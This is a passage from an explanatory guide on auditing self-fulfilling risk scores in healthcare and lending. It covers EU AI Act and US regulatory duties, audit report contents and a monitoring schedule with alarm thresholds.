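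Some philosophers, called prioritarians, hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. If preventing a bad outcome in the first group counts *w* times as much as preventing one in the second, the clinic should help the first group when

10 × *w* > 20

or in other words when *w* is above 2. No analysis of records can supply *w*, so the clinic has to choose it and defend the choice.

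Low expected benefit may also result from earlier neglect. A patient whom the hospital refused two years ago may now have a disease too advanced to treat, and a benefit rule would refuse the same patient again. Measuring benefit in years of life gained will tend to disadvantage older people and people with disabilities that shorten life. A group that has never received the help has no record of benefiting from it, so a rule that requires such a record will keep excluding the group, which is a new form of inherited self-fulfilment.

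These are good reasons not to allocate by expected benefit alone, but they don't make risk a better basis for allocation. Ranking people by risk also passes some of them over, and the organisation never learns how many extra bad outcomes result. The clinic could reserve 20 of its 100 places for the first group, knowing that this would lead to 112 bad outcomes instead of 110. Its managers may well find that acceptable.

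### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes credit scoring, public authorities' decisions on eligibility for benefits or healthcare, emergency triage, pricing of life and health insurance, and some predictions of reoffending. Scores in regulated products such as medical devices can also count as high-risk under a separate provision. Some public-service tools are not covered. For example, the European Commission says the benefits category excludes a tool that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support services, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility.

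As of December 2026, the European Union's main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

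A score already in use when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although scores meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore keep using an old score indefinitely without complying, and may be able to retrain it routinely if retraining doesn't count as a significant change.

Two of the postponed duties come close to addressing self-fulfilment. Under Article 10 in the European Commission's text, developers must state what they assume their training data measure and examine the data for harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A developer who examined the data properly would have to ask whether past refusals had caused the recorded outcomes, so this second duty could expose self-fulfilment already present in the data.

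The other is in *Article 15* of the European Commission's text, which covers systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs. This requirement could catch errors that grow with each update. It does not cover a fixed score, even one that causes harmful refusals from its first day, and it's unclear whether a model that developers retrain by hand once a year "continues to learn". Neither article requires anyone to estimate how refused people would have done with help.

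Article 15 also requires developers to declare a system's accuracy and to make it perform consistently throughout its life. The retrained score in the running example could meet both requirements. A useful score might do worse, because its accuracy can fall when help prevents the outcomes it predicts.

*Article 72* in the European Commission's text requires developers to monitor their systems after sale. They must collect data on performance, partly from the organisations that use the system, and check that the system still complies with the other requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which matters when two scores affect the same patients. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until the later dates. The right to an explanation in artificialintelligenceact.eu's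 *Article 86* appears to be in the same position.

The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. If the template included a field for the number of people helped at each score, ordinary performance monitoring would also be a first test of whether the score changes decisions.

*Article 26* in the European Commission's text will require organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a score that predicts insolvency within two years, so an auditor should ask for longer storage. Under the same article, banks will meet the monitoring duty if they follow existing financial rules on internal governance, but those rules may not require them to compare refused and accepted applicants.

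Since 27 July 2026, the amended Act has allowed developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Users are not required to do so, and the conditions could make an audit harder. Nobody outside the organisation may access the data, so an external auditor may have to write the analysis for the organisation's own staff to run. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, which makes it harder to check a year later that the correction worked.

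### What US law and device regulators require

US rules differ by sector. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or tell them how to get these, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Saying that the score was too low isn't enough. If the lender relied on a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to see that score and the main factors behind it. These notices help people correct errors, and an auditor can use the lender's file of reasons to check how often the score contributed to a refusal. Neither the notices nor the file shows whether the applicant would have repaid, or how the refusal affected them.

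The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision software from medical-device regulation. One condition is that the health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This review helps a doctor notice a mistake that conflicts with the patient's file, but not one that the model learned from past refusals.

A 2024 federal rule against discrimination in healthcare required hospitals that receive federal money to look for decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. An auditor should confirm that the rule is still in force before relying on it. Even where it applies, a hospital could miss a tool in which a patient's district is a proxy for race.

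Device regulators mostly ask about performance. In 2021 the US, Canadian and British regulators jointly published nonbinding principles, advising developers to monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining. US law lets a manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration agree in advance on a plan for later changes to a device, which can include retraining. If the plan requires retraining whenever calibration worsens, the retraining will regularly remove the main warning sign of a self-fulfilling score.

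| Duty or rule | Status in December 2026 | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| EU: examine training data for bias | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Inherited self-fulfilment, if developers ask who was refused |
| EU: limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Applies from the same dates | Errors that grow with updates, but not harm from a fixed score |
| EU: declare accuracy | Applies from the same dates | Accuracy only |
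| EU: monitor after sale | No practical effect before the same dates | Mainly accuracy, unless the plan includes who got help |
| EU: keep logs for six months | Applies from the same dates | Nothing alone, but logs are evidence on whether the score changes help |
| EU: permission to use sensitive data | In force | Unequal harm, if the organisation chooses to look |
| US: reasons for refusing credit | In force | How often the score lay behind a refusal |
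| US: reviewable basis for exempt clinical software | In force | Mistakes that conflict with the patient's file |
| Device regulators' joint principles | Guidance | Falling accuracy and some retraining problems |

An organisation could comply with everything in this table and never estimate how the people it refuses would have done with help.

### Writing the audit report

A good report lets a reader see which numbers come from data and which depend on a judgement. It should contain:

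- the predicted outcome and its time limit, the help, the gate, the model version, and the policy that serves as the comparison
- separate estimates for the two links, with their confidence intervals, and the harm they imply together
- the range of scores the estimates cover, and the number of refused people outside it
- each untestable assumption beside the number that depends on it, with how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the verdict
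- the verdicts on self-fulfilment, harm and justification, for each main group
- any records the organisation did not provide, who paid for the audit, and the organisation's reply
- the recommended change, its cost, who is responsible for it, and a date for checking whether it worked

The verdict should be specific enough for someone to dispute. Here is an invented example: "Among patients with scores from 30% to 45%, the score cut the chance of treatment by 27 points and caused about 81 extra bad outcomes per 1,000. Above 45%, we cannot determine its effect, because nobody in that range received treatment." A reader who thinks the second group would have benefited from treatment can then see what evidence is missing.

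### A monitoring schedule

Most organisations would have to connect records they now keep apart. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing AI models in use. They found many methods for detecting changes in data or documenting a model's history, but few that linked either to the people responsible for decisions. Many of the tools were prototypes that nobody had evaluated in realistic conditions. Some systems can automatically block a model update that fails a test, and an organisation could use this feature to stop any retraining on data that don't show who got help.

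| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Store a fixed copy of the model, score cases from the past year or two, and set the smallest harm worth detecting |
| Every week | Count how many people at each score got help, and how many places were free |
| Every month | Review overrides, complaints, and cases that never reached a decision |
| Every quarter | Compare refused people's outcomes with the launch model's predictions |
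| Before each retraining | Run the old and new versions on the same past cases, and check that staff have marked every refusal |
| Every year | Estimate the harm to each group, and update the results from any lottery places |
| When the help, the cut-off or the law changes | Test both links again |

The organisation needs to set limits for the quarterly comparison in advance. Suppose a hospital refuses 250 poor-outlook patients a quarter, and the launch model correctly gives them a 40% risk with treatment. If refusal did no harm, the observed rate of bad outcomes would usually fall within about 6 points of 40%. The chance of at least one false alarm over three years would be more than one in four with a limit of 46%, and about 2% with a limit of 49%. The hospital could investigate at 46% and suspend refusals at 49%. If refusal raised the rate by 5 points, most quarterly rates would stay below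 both limits, but a full year's figures would usually make the rise clear.

When the rate reaches 49% in a quarter, about 22 more patients than predicted have already done badly, so these limits suit help that the hospital can restore in time. They don't work for withdrawal of life support, because almost every patient who loses it dies whether or not the prognosis was right. For life support, the hospital should count how often doctors withdraw it from patients without clear signs of a poor outcome, and have an independent committee review each of those decisions before anyone acts on it.
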